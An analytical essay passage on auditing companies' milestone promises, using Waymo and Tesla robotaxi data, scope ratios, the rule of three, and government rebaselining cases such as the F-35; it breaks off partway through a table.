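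Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. At about 5 p.m., requests began to exceed what the remote staff could handle, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Over the 11 hours, its fleet logged 1,593 stoppage events, nearly two per car. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff or others had to retrieve the remaining vehicles manually.

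The company points out that some of the 1,593 stops had causes other than dark signals, such as ordinary congestion. It knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars themselves. San Francisco reported three events in which automated vehicles directly affected the fire department's response, but conceded that its records were incomplete. The company's count and the city's could both be right because they measure different things.

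Suppose 800 cars each send one request for help an hour, and each request takes a worker one minute. That is 800 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about 13 people busy. If a blackout makes every car send six requests an hour, the company needs 80 people immediately. With fewer, the backlog grows for as long as the blackout lasts. A service can therefore have a very low rate of assistance on a normal day and still depend on its control room. An auditor should ask for the longest wait for an answer as well as the average.

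Waymo says it has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. But it released figures on the stalled cars only after some pressure. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled at a hearing on 9 January. Waymo claimed the data were confidential. Three weeks later it released them voluntarily, while reserving the right to keep similar data secret in future.

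### What official records can establish

Official records carry more weight than press releases, but regulators often get the information from the company and don't check all of it.

| Record | Good evidence of | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Texas register | Which companies hold an authorization, and which vehicles they list | Area, hours, rides and remote help |
| California permits | The widest domain a company may use, and whether it needs a safety driver | How much of that domain it serves |
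| California quarterly reports | Rides, miles, unmet requests, stoppages | Whatever the company redacts |
| Federal crash reports | Individual crashes, and so some of the places where vehicles drive | Miles driven without a crash |

The applicant or the manufacturer, rather than the state, claims that a vehicle in the Texas register has reached Level 4. This register is the easiest to overinterpret because state law SB 2807 defines an automated vehicle as one capable of Level 4 or 5, which makes a listing look like an official finding. The Senate Research Center notes that the department must approve any complete application. The company's written statement covers compliance with traffic law, a recording device, insurance and the minimal risk condition. The vehicle has to handle failures only within its intended ODD, however small.

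According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, an authorization never expires, and the company adds vehicles to its own list and removes them. It has 30 days to report any material change. The department can suspend an authorization if a vehicle endangers the public, but says it is unlikely to act unless someone has suffered, or could suffer, serious injury. A company that exaggerated its progress without hurting anyone would probably face little risk of suspension. Anyone can look up a company in the register, according to Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026). An auditor who saves the vehicle list on the day of a deadline has an upper limit on the fleet the company declared.

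California collects much more. Companies need a permit from the state's motor vehicle department, which approves the ODD, and another from CPUC to carry passengers. They report every quarter on their trips, including census tracts and the number of incidents and complaints. Until recently they did not have to report in detail on cars that stopped when they should have been moving, as CPUC noted in its 2024 decision to change the rules. The figures on remote help exist largely because of that change.

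Companies can ask to keep parts of these reports confidential, which leaves gaps in the public versions. The reports also contain mistakes. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* lists several corrections by Waymo, which had left out trips by guests of its employees in one case and included miles from test cars and employee-only cars in another. These errors matter because a claim about the user base depends on distinguishing insiders from the public. An auditor should save each version of a report and be ready to revise a close verdict.

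Companies operating in California must report a collision to both the state and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within a day, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*. The federal agency has collected crash reports on automated vehicles nationwide since 2021. Its published data have included whether an operator was in the vehicle, which can expose a safety driver in a service that calls itself driverless. But crash reports do little to show that a service is small or safe, because a company with no reports may have driven very little.

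### Scope ratios

Once the promise and the delivery are both on record, the auditor can compare them by calculating a scope ratio, the amount delivered divided by the amount promised, separately for domain, user base and autonomy. If the promise left a field blank, the amount promised depends on how the auditor interprets the promise. The invented firm exceeded its promised domain and user base if the promise meant the literal minimum (one car, one block, one passenger), but fell far short if it meant what an ordinary listener would understand.

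| Part | Promised | Delivered | Scope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | All trips within the city | 3% of them | 0.03 |
| User base | 900,000 residents | 200 invited riders | 0.0002 |
| Autonomy | No employee on any ride | An employee on every ride | 0 |

The unit matters as much as the interpretation. If the auditor measured the domain by area, the ratio would be 0.08 instead of 0.03, so the original record should state the unit.

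Averaging the three ratios into a single score gives absurd results, such as ranking an ordinary taxi company above a driverless service. The taxi company serves every address and every resident, but with a driver in every car. Measured against a promise of driverless taxis, its ratios are 1, 1 and 0, which average 0.67. A driverless service that delivered 60% of the promise on each part would average 0.6.

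Multiplying the ratios corrects this, since the taxi company scores 0 and the driverless service scores 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22. But multiplication assumes that the parts are independent, and they rarely are. Suppose half of a city's trips fall within a service's domain, and people with access to the app make half of all trips. The product is 25%, but the service can carry 50% of trips if those people make all their trips inside the domain, and none if they make them all outside it.

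The overlap between two shares *a* and *b* can range from *a* + *b* − 1, or zero if that is negative, up to the smaller of the two. With three parts, the range can be wide even when every ratio is high. Three ratios of 0.8 have a product of 0.51, but the true share of trips could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8.

A score calculated as a product also hides progress. If the invented firm extended its service to every street and every resident but kept a monitor in each car, its score would remain 0. That score would be correct as a measure of whether the firm had delivered a driverless service, but it would poorly describe what the firm had achieved since June.

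The auditor should report the three ratios separately. If there is enough data on individual trips, it is also worth directly measuring the share of all promised trips that a resident could have taken in a car with no employee aboard, since multiplying the ratios only estimates it.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Companies may also point to a clean record as evidence that a system works. The strength of that evidence depends on how many miles the record covers. If an event happens at a constant average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is *e* to the power −*rn*. That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* miles without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

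If the invented firm's ten cars each make 20 three-mile trips a day, they cover 6,000 miles in the first ten days. If no one is injured, the firm can rule out only rates above one injury per 2,000 miles, while American drivers average more than a million miles between police-reported injury crashes. Aurora's first 1,200 driverless miles, taken alone, could rule out only rates above one event per 400 miles, though the company also had evidence from years of supervised driving.

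Rare events take many miles to measure. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its own death rate was no higher, a company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death. At the pace Waymo drove in California in the third quarter of 2026, that would take almost two years. A single event in *n* miles raises the upper bound on the rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so a company that stops counting just before its first crash can make its record look better than it is.

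The rule works for coverage too. An earlier version of the invented firm's question asked whether residents could book a ride between 95% of addresses. An auditor could pick 60 pairs of addresses at random and try to book each trip. If all 60 succeeded, the upper bound on the share of pairs without service would be 3/60, or 5%, which is just low enough to answer yes.

The bound holds only for conditions like those in which the cars drove the recorded miles. Miles with a safety driver measure how well the car and the driver perform together, and a major software update can make older miles less relevant. Even a perfect record under Cruise's first permit, which covered 30 cars driving at night at no more than 30 miles per hour, would have been weak evidence of how the cars would handle downtown San Francisco at rush hour.

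## Telling a justified change of scope from a quiet one

A low scope ratio doesn't show whether the company had a good reason for delivering less, or whether it told anyone. These questions are separate, since a company can hide a cut it had good reason to make, or openly admit that bad planning caused one. Project management research helps with both, because large projects often change their goals and researchers have had inside access to some of them.

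### The case for cutting scope

A team that is running late can move the date, accept lower quality or deliver less. For a system that drives people, lower quality is usually the worst choice. Many software teams therefore agree in advance to keep the date and cut features if necessary, which is called timeboxing.

A common way to decide what to drop first is the MoSCoW method, which sorts features into "must have", "should have", "could have" and "won't have this time". The usual guidance is to plan no more than about 60% of the effort for must-haves. If a team has 100 weeks of work available and expects the must-haves to take 60, that work can overrun by two-thirds before it threatens the date. *Are You Biting Off More Than You Can Chew?* (Bjarnason, Wnuk and Regnell, 2012) describes a similar logic in Scrum and extreme programming, two popular ways to organize software work. Teams build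 the most valuable features first, so they may still be able to launch if the work runs late.

This is a good defense of a narrow launch only if the team sorted the features before it got into trouble and the customer agreed. For a public milestone, the wording of the promise is the closest thing to the customer's agreement, so the invented firm could call citywide coverage a should-have, but not the removal of the employee. A company that uses the method also has a written list of what the launch will leave out, and could publish it.

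Starting small also limits harm. Suppose a software fault causes one injury per 10,000 miles, and the firm keeps its cars running for the week it needs to trace the cause after the first injury. Ten cars that each drive 60 miles a day would cover 4,200 miles in that week and cause 0.42 further injuries on average. Five hundred cars would cause 21, though they would reveal the fault sooner (after about eight hours on average, against 17 days for the small fleet). Monitors reduce the harm further if they can step in before a crash.

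### How projects take on too much

Companies often have to cut scope because of overscoping, the software researchers' term for planning more work than the available staff can do. Bjarnason and colleagues studied it at a company with about 5,000 employees that made embedded systems, meaning devices and the software that runs them. A major release took about two years and added 60 to 80 features. The researchers interviewed nine employees, then presented the results to six others and gave them a questionnaire. All 15 recognized overscoping as a problem.

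The six respondents each divided 100 points among the possible causes. Of the 600 points, 275 went to the constant arrival of new requirements from many directions and 140 to the lack of a clear overall goal. Enthusiasm also played a part. One coordinator recalled that the developers approved many features at an early milestone because they "really wanted that functionality". Only one respondent blamed managers for dictating both the scope and the deadline, and gave that cause 20 points. This cause probably matters more for public milestones, since a chief executive can announce both the scope and the deadline before the engineers have estimated either.

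The six respondents agreed that overscoping led to delays and poor quality. One interviewee had worked on a team that was already fully loaded when customers' late requests arrived, so it had to deliver them late or at lower quality. This supports the case for cutting scope early. The evidence that timeboxing and similar methods solve the problem is weaker. Employees told Bjarnason and colleagues that the company dropped fewer features after it introduced a single priority list and mixed teams. But the company had only partly adopted the new methods, and the study did not measure the change. One of the researchers had worked there and drew on that experience to form the hypothesis.

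An earlier study, apparently of the same company, did count the features. *What Happened to Our Features?*, by Wnuk, Regnell and Karlsson, presents "feature survival charts" for three projects. Time runs along the bottom of the chart, and each feature has a horizontal line that is green while the feature is in the plan and red after the company drops it. The features are sorted with the longest-lasting at the top, so a large cut shows up as a red step.

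| Project | Features considered | Weeks observed | Scope changes | Changes per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 223 | 77 | 237 | 1.1 |
| B | 531 | 39 | 807 | 1.5 |
| C | 174 | 20 | 43 | 0.2 |

Projects A and C changed at about the same weekly rate, a little over one change per 100 features. Project C appears much more stable because the researchers followed it for only 20 weeks. Project B changed about three times as fast as the other two. Removals outnumbered additions in all three. The company's guidelines called for settling most of the scope by the second planning milestone, but most of project A's changes came after it, including large cuts about 300 days into the project.

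A manager also gave reasons for 120 of project A's removals. The most common was a "stakeholder business decision" (33%), followed by a lack of resources (29%) and changes to the product range (9%). The first reason identifies who made the decision but not why. A lack of resources is easier to check. In one case the company added a batch of features after the final planning milestone, then removed them mainly because it had too few developers.

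These rates come from projects at a single company, so they may not hold elsewhere. But they suggest that an auditor should expect ordinary projects to drop features, and should not treat a cut as a sign of bad faith. Outsiders can also easily miss a cut. Some of the company's customers asked for features that it had planned and then removed.

### When a new goal hides an old failure

Governments can formally change a project's goals through rebaselining, in which managers replace the cost, schedule or performance targets and judge the project against the new ones. This can be sensible, because a schedule that has become impossible is no use for managing a project, but it can also make a failing project look healthy.

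The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, surveyed the managers of 180 projects for *Information Technology* (2008). It chose the projects at random from 778 major federal computing projects and got answers for 99% of the sample. Agencies had rebaselined about 48% of the projects. Of those, they had rebaselined 51% at least twice and 11% at least four times. The most was seven times, for a housing department system that handled rental assistance.

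Managers could give more than one reason for the latest change. They cited new requirements, objectives or scope for 55% of the rebaselined projects, a change in funding for 44%, and an inaccurate original baseline for 14%. They cited overruns caused by the project's own performance for only 4%, and overruns caused by the contractor's performance also for 4%.

Those last figures are hard to trust fully, because the managers were judging their own projects and outside causes are more comfortable to report. GAO also listed five rebaselined projects that it had examined in detail, whose costs had risen by 23% to 234%. The cost of the Coast Guard's Rescue 21, for example, rose from $250 million to $711 million, and its schedule slipped by five years. New requirements could account for some of that. But the survey category combines projects that gained features with projects that lost them, so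 it can't show how often agencies used a new baseline to deliver less.

Agency policies at the time did little to separate good reasons for a new baseline from bad ones. GAO compared the policies of 24 agencies with five recommended practices, and none fully met all five. Fourteen policies fully described when a new baseline was warranted, but only five fully covered who should validate it and how. Only six fully covered how to document the decision, including why the old plan had failed. The follow-up record for GAO's *Information Technology* shows that the government issued common guidance in 2010 and that most agencies then fixed their policies, but the Environmental Protection Agency, the Department of Energy and the Office of Personnel Management did not.

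Better policies did not stop the overruns. GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) still found that federal IT projects too often ran late and over budget. Rebaselining also remains common, at least in the Department of Homeland Security, whose largest programs GAO reviews every year.

One of those programs, a heavy icebreaker called the Polar Security Cutter, shows how a new baseline can turn a fail into a pass. In GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2025), it was the only one of 17 programs not meeting its current goals. In January 2025 the department approved new goals, under which the first ship would arrive nine years late and cost about $3.4 billion, nearly as much as three ships under the first baseline. In GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), the icebreaker was meeting its goals.

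Eighteen of the 19 programs in the 2026 review were meeting their current goals. But 15 of the 19 had revised their goals, 11 of them at least three times, and 12 had delayed the date for full capability. Costs had risen by $11.4 billion, or 26%, from the first baselines. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who read only the results against current goals would think that the department almost never misses its goals.

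Part of the cost increase reflects added scope rather than failure. The National Security Cutter program's costs rose by $3.5 billion, mainly because Congress ordered three more cutters than the original eight. A cybersecurity program grew by $4 billion as the government added functions to it. Together, these increases equal about two-thirds of the total. A helicopter program moved its completion date by six years after raising its order from 20 aircraft to 35. An auditor who counted every revision as a retreat would misjudge all three programs, so auditors need to check whether a project grew or shrank.

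Program offices don't always record enough information to check whether a change was justified. GAO examined the revision histories of five programs and found that three did not consistently give reasons for changes. A customs system had eight entries that described what had changed but not why, even though the program had twice broken its limits. The other two programs, an airport identity-checking program and the Coast Guard's Offshore Patrol Cutter, kept good records but had still departed from their original plans. The first had moved its full-capability date from 2022 to 2049, and the second declared another schedule breach in July 2025.

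### Keeping the first baseline in view

Congress had already dealt with a version of this problem at the Pentagon. The Nunn-McCurdy amendment, from the early 1980s, requires the Defense Department to notify Congress when the unit cost of a major weapon grows too much. For years, the department could keep reported growth low by adopting a new baseline, which GAO says reset the measurement to zero. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2006, Congress required cost growth to be measured against the original baseline as well as the current one.

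| Type of breach | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | At least 15% | At least 30% |
| Critical | At least 25% | At least 50% |

A program is in breach if it reaches either figure in a row. After a critical breach, the law presumes that the department will cancel the program unless the Secretary of Defense certifies, among other things, that the program is essential to national security and that no cheaper alternative would meet the need.

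Suppose a missile first costs $100,000, and the Pentagon sets a new baseline each time the price rises by 14%. The price goes to $114,000, then about $130,000, $148,000 and $169,000. No single rise reaches the 15% that would count as a breach against the current baseline. Measured against the original baseline, the increase is a significant breach after the third rise and a critical one after the fourth.

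Scope can shrink in the same way. If a company cuts its plan by a fifth three times and delivers each new plan in full, it will have a perfect record against its latest promise while delivering 51% of the first one (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). An auditor should therefore report two scope ratios for each part of a promise, one against the original baseline and one against the current one. The gap between them shows how much of the apparent success comes from changing the target. Setting thresholds in advance, as Congress did, also helps, because nobody can then choose them to suit a particular company.

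The law is still a poor guide to how much a weapon can do, because it measures cost. Unit cost includes a share of development spending, so cutting the order can cause a breach even if every unit costs the same to build. For example, a program with $10 billion in development costs that plans to build 100 aircraft for $100 million each has a unit cost of $200 million. If the Pentagon buys only 50, the unit cost rises to $300 million, a critical breach. The Navy's Zumwalt destroyer had such a breach in 2010 after the Navy cut its order to three ships. But if the aircraft program kept all 100 aircraft and left out an expensive radar, the unit cost would fall and there would be no breach.

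### How bad news gets lost

The people who announce a milestone may not know how far the project has shrunk. Snow, Keil and Wallace surveyed software project managers in 2007 about their status reports to superiors. They found that managers biased the reports 60% of the time and were twice as likely to make the project look better as to make it look worse, so about 40% of all reports were too optimistic.

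The managers could also be wrong about how their projects were going, so the researchers modeled how bias and honest error combine. They estimated that only 10% to 15% of the biased reports were accurate, which happened when a manager's pessimism canceled out a mistake. Reports on high-risk projects were about as biased as those on low-risk ones, so executives can't protect themselves just by reading the reports on their riskiest projects more carefully.

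In a 2009 study, Iacovou, Thompson and Smith surveyed 561 project managers and found that optimistic reporting was associated with worse project performance. They also linked biased reporting to the manager's relationship with the executive who received the report, including how much the manager trusted the executive. A survey can't establish whether the optimistic reporting or the poor performance came first, since managers of failing projects have more to hide. Both studies also relied on managers to describe their own conduct, and they may have understated the bias.

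If several layers of managers each make the news sound a little better, a chief executive could sincerely announce a success that the engineers would not recognize. An auditor should therefore judge what the company disclosed rather than its motives. An honest mistake also misleads the public, and outsiders can rarely prove that anyone intended to deceive.

### Six checks

The evidence on descoping and rebaselining suggests six checks for a change of scope. Suppose the invented firm's June press release mentions no limits, but a help page published the same day lists the district, the hours and the monitors.

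| Check | What passes | The invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company announce the change before the deadline? | A dated statement while people were still relying on the promise | No |
| Was the announcement as prominent as the promise? | A similar speaker, channel and position on the page | No |
| Did it name what it had dropped? | A comparison with the original promise | No: the help page gives only the current limits |
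| Did it give a specific reason? | One that outsiders could at least partly check | No |
| Did it give a date for the rest? | A date for each missing part | No |
| Did expansion follow? | Rising scope ratios by a review date set in advance | Too early to know |

The answers shouldn't be added up into a score, because they are evidence about different things. Whether the company narrowed the milestone quietly depends on how prominently it disclosed the change and how clearly it explained what was missing. The invented firm fails on both, so its change was quiet even if it had an excellent safety reason. The reason matters for deciding whether the cut was justified. A date for delivering the remaining scope, and later expansion, help show whether the company was launching in stages or had given up on part of the plan.

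Prominence is the easiest of these to dispute, so a rule helps. If the chief executive made the promise in a headline, a reader who sees only the headline and first paragraph of the launch announcement should learn about the main reductions. If the company made the promise in a social media post, it should disclose the change in another post from the same account. A help page or a footnote in a regulatory filing isn't enough in either case, though both are useful evidence of what the company knew.

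An early announcement is better than a late one because investors and customers can still change their plans. But it would be wrong to condemn a company for putting the monitors back after discovering a serious fault three days before launch. If it announces the change prominently on launch day, it fails the check on timing but has still narrowed the scope openly.

"Safety" and "business reasons" are too general to pass the check on reasons. "We are keeping monitors in the cars because the cars brake too late for cyclists at dusk" is specific, and it implies a test that the cars must pass before the monitors leave. The auditor often can't verify even a specific reason, and should then record it as the company's explanation rather than as a fact.

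Expansion takes time, so any verdict on it has to be provisional. It is reasonable to first review a taxi service after twelve months, though Waymo took almost two years to open driverless rides to the public after its supervised launch near Phoenix. Later expansion shows that the company meant to go further, but the original milestone still counts as late because the narrow launch didn't meet it.

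### The F-35's many finish lines

The F-35 fighter is a useful test of the checks because its best-known milestone, initial operational capability, has a flexible definition. Each military service sets its own criteria for declaring that it has enough aircraft, trained people and support to start using a new weapon. In 2001 the program expected the services to reach that point between 2010 and 2012. Instead, its costs rose so much that it had a critical Nunn-McCurdy breach in 2010. The Pentagon certified the program so that it could continue, and gave it a new baseline in 2012.

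The services told Congress in 2013 what they would now require. The Marine Corps planned to make its declaration between July and December 2015, with at least ten aircraft running an interim software version called Block 2B. It made the declaration on 31 July 2015, with ten aircraft.

The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, whose office assesses weapons independently of the services, was much less positive. His annual report for fiscal 2015 warned that in combat these aircraft would need to avoid many threats and rely on help from other forces. Each could carry only two bombs and two air-to-air missiles, and pilots could not yet use a gun. The Pentagon had also canceled a planned operational evaluation of Block 2B.

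The Air Force declared the same milestone in August 2016 with Block 3i, which offered much the same capability on newer computers. The Navy waited until February 2019 and used Block 3F, which was supposed to provide the full combat capability of the original development program. Someone who recorded only the three declarations would have missed large differences in what the aircraft could do.

The Marine Corps does fairly well on the checks. It set out its criteria two years before the deadline, and its announcement gave the software version and the number of aircraft. The fuller software did follow, although late. The Marine Corps does worse on naming what was missing, because its announcement listed the missions the aircraft could fly and left the test office to describe their limits. On balance, this was open descoping. The Marine Corps was on time by the 2013 criteria but at least two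 and a half years late by the 2001 plan.

The F-35's next upgrade, Block 4, was meant to add new weapons, sensors and electronic warfare equipment. In September 2025, GAO reported that the upgrade was more than $6 billion over its original cost estimate and would finish in 2031 at the earliest, at least five years late. The program office had decided to reduce the number of capabilities to deliver the rest more predictably. Some of the capabilities it left out depended on a later engine upgrade.

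This was also an open change with a plausible reason, but the office had not yet finished estimating the cost of the smaller upgrade. The Pentagon was also turning Block 4 into a separate subprogram with its own baseline. That should make future cost growth easier to see, since the Pentagon had previously combined Block 4's costs with those of the rest of the F-35. But it also creates a familiar risk that later reports will compare Block 4 only with the reduced plan, so an auditor would need to keep the original list of capabilities to notice what was cut.

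Delivery counts can also mislead. In July 2024 the Pentagon resumed accepting new F-35s after a year-long pause, even though their interim software was good enough only for training. It withheld part of the payment for each aircraft until the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, supplied the missing capability. The public has nothing similar to withhold when a company announces an AI milestone, so it depends much more on disclosure.

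### Could scoring make launches less safe?

Developers may object that this scrutiny would punish caution. If investors and journalists treat ten supervised cars as a failure, a company has a reason to remove the monitors too early. The objection is serious because poor quality in an automated car can kill someone. Quality often suffered in the overloaded teams that Bjarnason and colleagues studied, which had trouble keeping to both the scope and the date.

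The usual reply is that disclosure doesn't make the deployment less safe. The invented firm can add "with a safety monitor in every car, in one district" to its press release without changing the cars or the streets they use. The checks penalize the firm for claiming that it launched without monitors, not for using them.

That reply is right about the cars but incomplete about the company. Suppose the company expects to lose $50 million in funding if it admits that it still needs monitors. As long as it can hide them, it can keep both the monitors and the money. If it has to disclose them, it must give up one or the other, and it might give up the monitors, so secrecy can protect safety in this narrow sense.

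But the money would come from investors who believed something false, and passengers would lose the chance to decide whether to ride in a car that still needed supervision. Companies that expect to get away with quiet narrowing can also make bolder promises, which create much of the pressure to launch too early. The surveys and audits of project management do not show which effect is larger. Scrutiny could also lead companies to make vaguer promises to avoid being caught, though this side effect is less dangerous.

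Scorers can reduce the pressure through how they record the result. They can record open descoping as descoping rather than failure, and note when the company gave a specific safety reason for it. They can also refuse to count the removal of a monitor as progress until the company offers evidence that the car can operate without one. A scorer who gave ten supervised cars the same mark as no cars would give the company a reason to remove the monitors.

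## A worked case: Tesla's robotaxi promises

Tesla has promised self-driving cars for ten years, usually with a date, and now runs a driverless taxi service. Its record therefore includes outright misses and promises kept late or in part. The best evidence comes from Tesla's filings and investor calls, from Reuters and from the Texas register. The trade site Electrek has followed the promises closely but is a harsh critic of Tesla, so its figures deserve more weight than its judgments.

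### The promises

In October 2016 Tesla announced that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving, and it began selling the future software as an option. Tesla told buyers on its website that they would only have to get in and tell the car where to go. It also warned them that the feature depended on testing and regulatory approval, and that it could not say when the feature would be ready. The only firm date came from the chief executive, Elon Musk, who said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. An auditor should log the product and the demonstration as separate promises, because only the demonstration had a deadline.

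In April 2019 Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. He meant owners' cars, which a software update would turn into taxis, and he added that regulators would not approve them everywhere.

Musk's next promise, in January 2025, was much more modest. He said Tesla would launch a paid service in Austin in June, with no one in the car. *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (Reuters, via BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that a month after the launch he made a more ambitious claim. He said that, subject to regulatory approval, the network would grow at a "hyper-exponential rate" and be available to half the US population by the end of 2025.

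By October 2025, the target was eight to ten metro areas by the end of the year, with no safety drivers in large parts of Austin. In its summary of the call, the software company VectorShift omitted "large" and wrote "at least parts of Austin", a target that Tesla could meet by removing safety drivers on a few streets.

| Date | Entry | Domain | User base | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2016 | Promise, no firm date | Wherever the owner wants to go | Buyers of the option | The owner only names a destination |
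| Dec 2026 | Delivery | Most roads, in countries that allow it | About 1.5 million paying customers | The driver must supervise |
| Apr 2019 | Promise for 2020 | Wherever regulators approve | Riders in over a million cars | No driver |
| Dec 2020 | Delivery | None | None | None |
| Jan 2025 | Promise for June 2025 | Austin | Paying customers | No one in the car |
| June 2025 | Delivery | South Austin, 6 a.m. to midnight, limited in bad weather | Invited riders, about ten cars | A monitor in every car |
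| July 2025 | Promise for end of 2025 | Half the US population | Blank | No driver |
| Oct 2025 | Promise for end of 2025 | 8 to 10 metro areas | Blank | No safety drivers in large parts of Austin |
| Dec 2025 | Delivery | Parts of Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area | People with the app | A monitor in Austin, a driver in the Bay Area |
| Oct 2026 | Promise for spring 2027 | Tesla's robotaxi zones | Owners of newer cars | No supervision by the owner |

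Tesla did not keep its 2019 promise, even if Musk meant only a million cars with the right hardware rather than a million taxis in service. The computer Tesla presented to investors at the time was Hardware 3, and the company has since acknowledged that cars with it cannot support unsupervised driving.

### Ten cars and a monitor

Tesla opened its Austin service on 22 June 2025. According to S&P Global, the service used about ten Model Y cars, charged a flat fare of $4.20 and had an employee in the passenger seat of every car as a safety monitor. Most invitations went to prominent online supporters of the company.

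Tesla had kept its January promise on the date, the city and the fare, but not its promise that the car would be empty. Whether this was quiet narrowing depends on the reduction. Tesla cut the fleet and the domain openly, since Musk had said in May that it would start with about ten cars in the parts of Austin it considered safest. Putting an employee aboard as a monitor is harder to excuse. Tesla told invited riders about the monitor, and journalists soon reported it, but Musk had promised on an investor call that the car would be empty and does not appear to have withdrawn that promise as publicly before the launch. Prediction markets had to resolve the same ambiguity.

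The first paid rides without a monitor came in January 2026, seven months late. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, clearly disclosed at the time that the company was mixing a few cars without monitors into a fleet that mostly still had them. Tesla said less about the employees who followed some of these cars in a second vehicle.

According to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), the company launched unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April. Miami, Orlando and Tampa followed in July. The Bay Area, where service began in the summer of 2025, still had a driver in every car.

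Tesla probably removed the last monitors from its Austin robotaxis around the end of that summer. The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows* reports that volunteers logged 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks and found no monitor on any ride. By the rule of three, this puts the share of Austin rides with a monitor below about 1.8% (3/170), if the logged rides were typical. They may not have been, since the volunteers are enthusiasts who may travel at particular times and in particular districts.

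### Cars, square miles and hours

Nobody outside Tesla had an official count of its Texas fleet until the state's new rules took effect on 28 May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026) found 42 Tesla vehicles on the register that day, against 577 for Waymo. Tesla's figure may leave out cars that still had monitors, if the company regarded the monitor as a human driver, but it is a reasonable estimate of how many cars Tesla was ready to run without a monitor.

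The register then grew faster than the service. In September the Chinese commentator AI唱反调 (2026), in *特斯拉Robotaxi下月冲24小时*, put the Texas total at 420 (375 Model Ys and 45 Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat taxi without a steering wheel or pedals). Outside trackers estimated that about 200 cars were cleared for unsupervised rides and about 85 were active nationwide. A scorer who treated the register as the working fleet would have overstated the fleet's size by a factor of about five.

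By early December the fleet was much larger by any count. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* cites a tracker's figure of more than 1,300 vehicles, up from 10 to 12 at launch.

The Austin zone grew too, from about 272 square miles earlier in 2026 to 443 in November and 689 at the start of December, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). The December zone is more than twice the area of the city. But enthusiasts found they could not get rides in some places inside the boundary, so the auditor should test addresses before relying on the area figure.

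Tesla cut the service's hours while rapidly expanding the area it covered. In August 2026 it moved closing time from 2 a.m. to 10 p.m. and gave no reason, as AI唱反调 points out. The service had launched with an 18-hour day and now had a 16-hour one. Someone who needed a ride home from a late shift could no longer use it.

### How many miles were driverless?

Reuters reported that paying customers had traveled 2.5 million miles in Tesla's robotaxis by the company's second-quarter investor call on 22 July 2026, including 380,000 miles (15%) without a monitor in the car. Someone who assumed that all 2.5 million miles were driverless would have overestimated the driverless mileage almost sevenfold.

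The 15% is a cumulative share, though, so it lags behind a quickly changing service. It includes a year of rides from before most of the monitors left and all the Bay Area rides. An auditor who wants to know how the service works today should ask for the latest month's share.

Tesla's mileage totals rose steeply after that. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that the company announced a million unsupervised miles on 3 September. By the next investor call, on 21 October, it had nearly two million. On 2 December Tesla announced ten million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari could not establish whether that total included supervised rides or testing.

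Judging by other published figures, most of the ten million miles were probably driverless, though Tesla's post didn't specify this. In its best week up to late October, the fleet drove 558,000 miles without a monitor, or about 80,000 a day. By early December, 凤凰网 reports, it was driving about 230,000 miles a day, nearly three times its pace of six weeks earlier. That earlier pace is close to Tesla's 80,000, which suggests that both figures describe monitor-free driving. If the weekly total rose steadily in between, the fleet added six or seven million miles, which would bring the unsupervised total to eight or nine million.

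The same figures imply growth of about 18% a week. On the July call (transcribed in AllMind, 2026), Elluswamy said he expected weekly unsupervised miles to keep growing at double-digit rates through the end of the year. In early December, Tesla was on course to meet that expectation.

Musk's comparison with Waymo was less careful. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that he said the race "was never a real contest" after a chart showed Tesla ahead in Austin, with 438,000 driverless miles in a week against Waymo's 406,000. The chart compared Tesla's best week so far, ending 18 October, with Waymo's weekly average for April to June. Across all markets, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring, seven times Tesla's best week. By December Tesla had reached about two-fifths of that average, a remarkable gain in six weeks, though Waymo had presumably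 grown too.

Lambert's figures also show that the service was concentrated in Austin. If Tesla's best week nationally was the same week, Austin accounted for 78% of its monitor-free miles, and the other five metro areas together accounted for about 120,000 miles. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives all six areas the same status, "Ramping Unsupervised", but it lists the Bay Area separately as "Safety Driver", the kind of disclosure an auditor should want from every company.

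### Scope ratios

The promises of July and October 2025 had the same deadline, so they are useful for comparing an original baseline with a later one. Half the US population is about 170 million people. To be generous to Tesla, the table counts every resident of a metro area as served once any part of it has service, even though the Miami zone, for example, initially covered mostly West Miami and a strip toward two neighboring suburbs. It also uses the lower end of "8 to 10".

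| Promise and unit | Promised | At the deadline | Ratio | Autumn 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis in service (2020) | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | About 1,300 | 0.001 |
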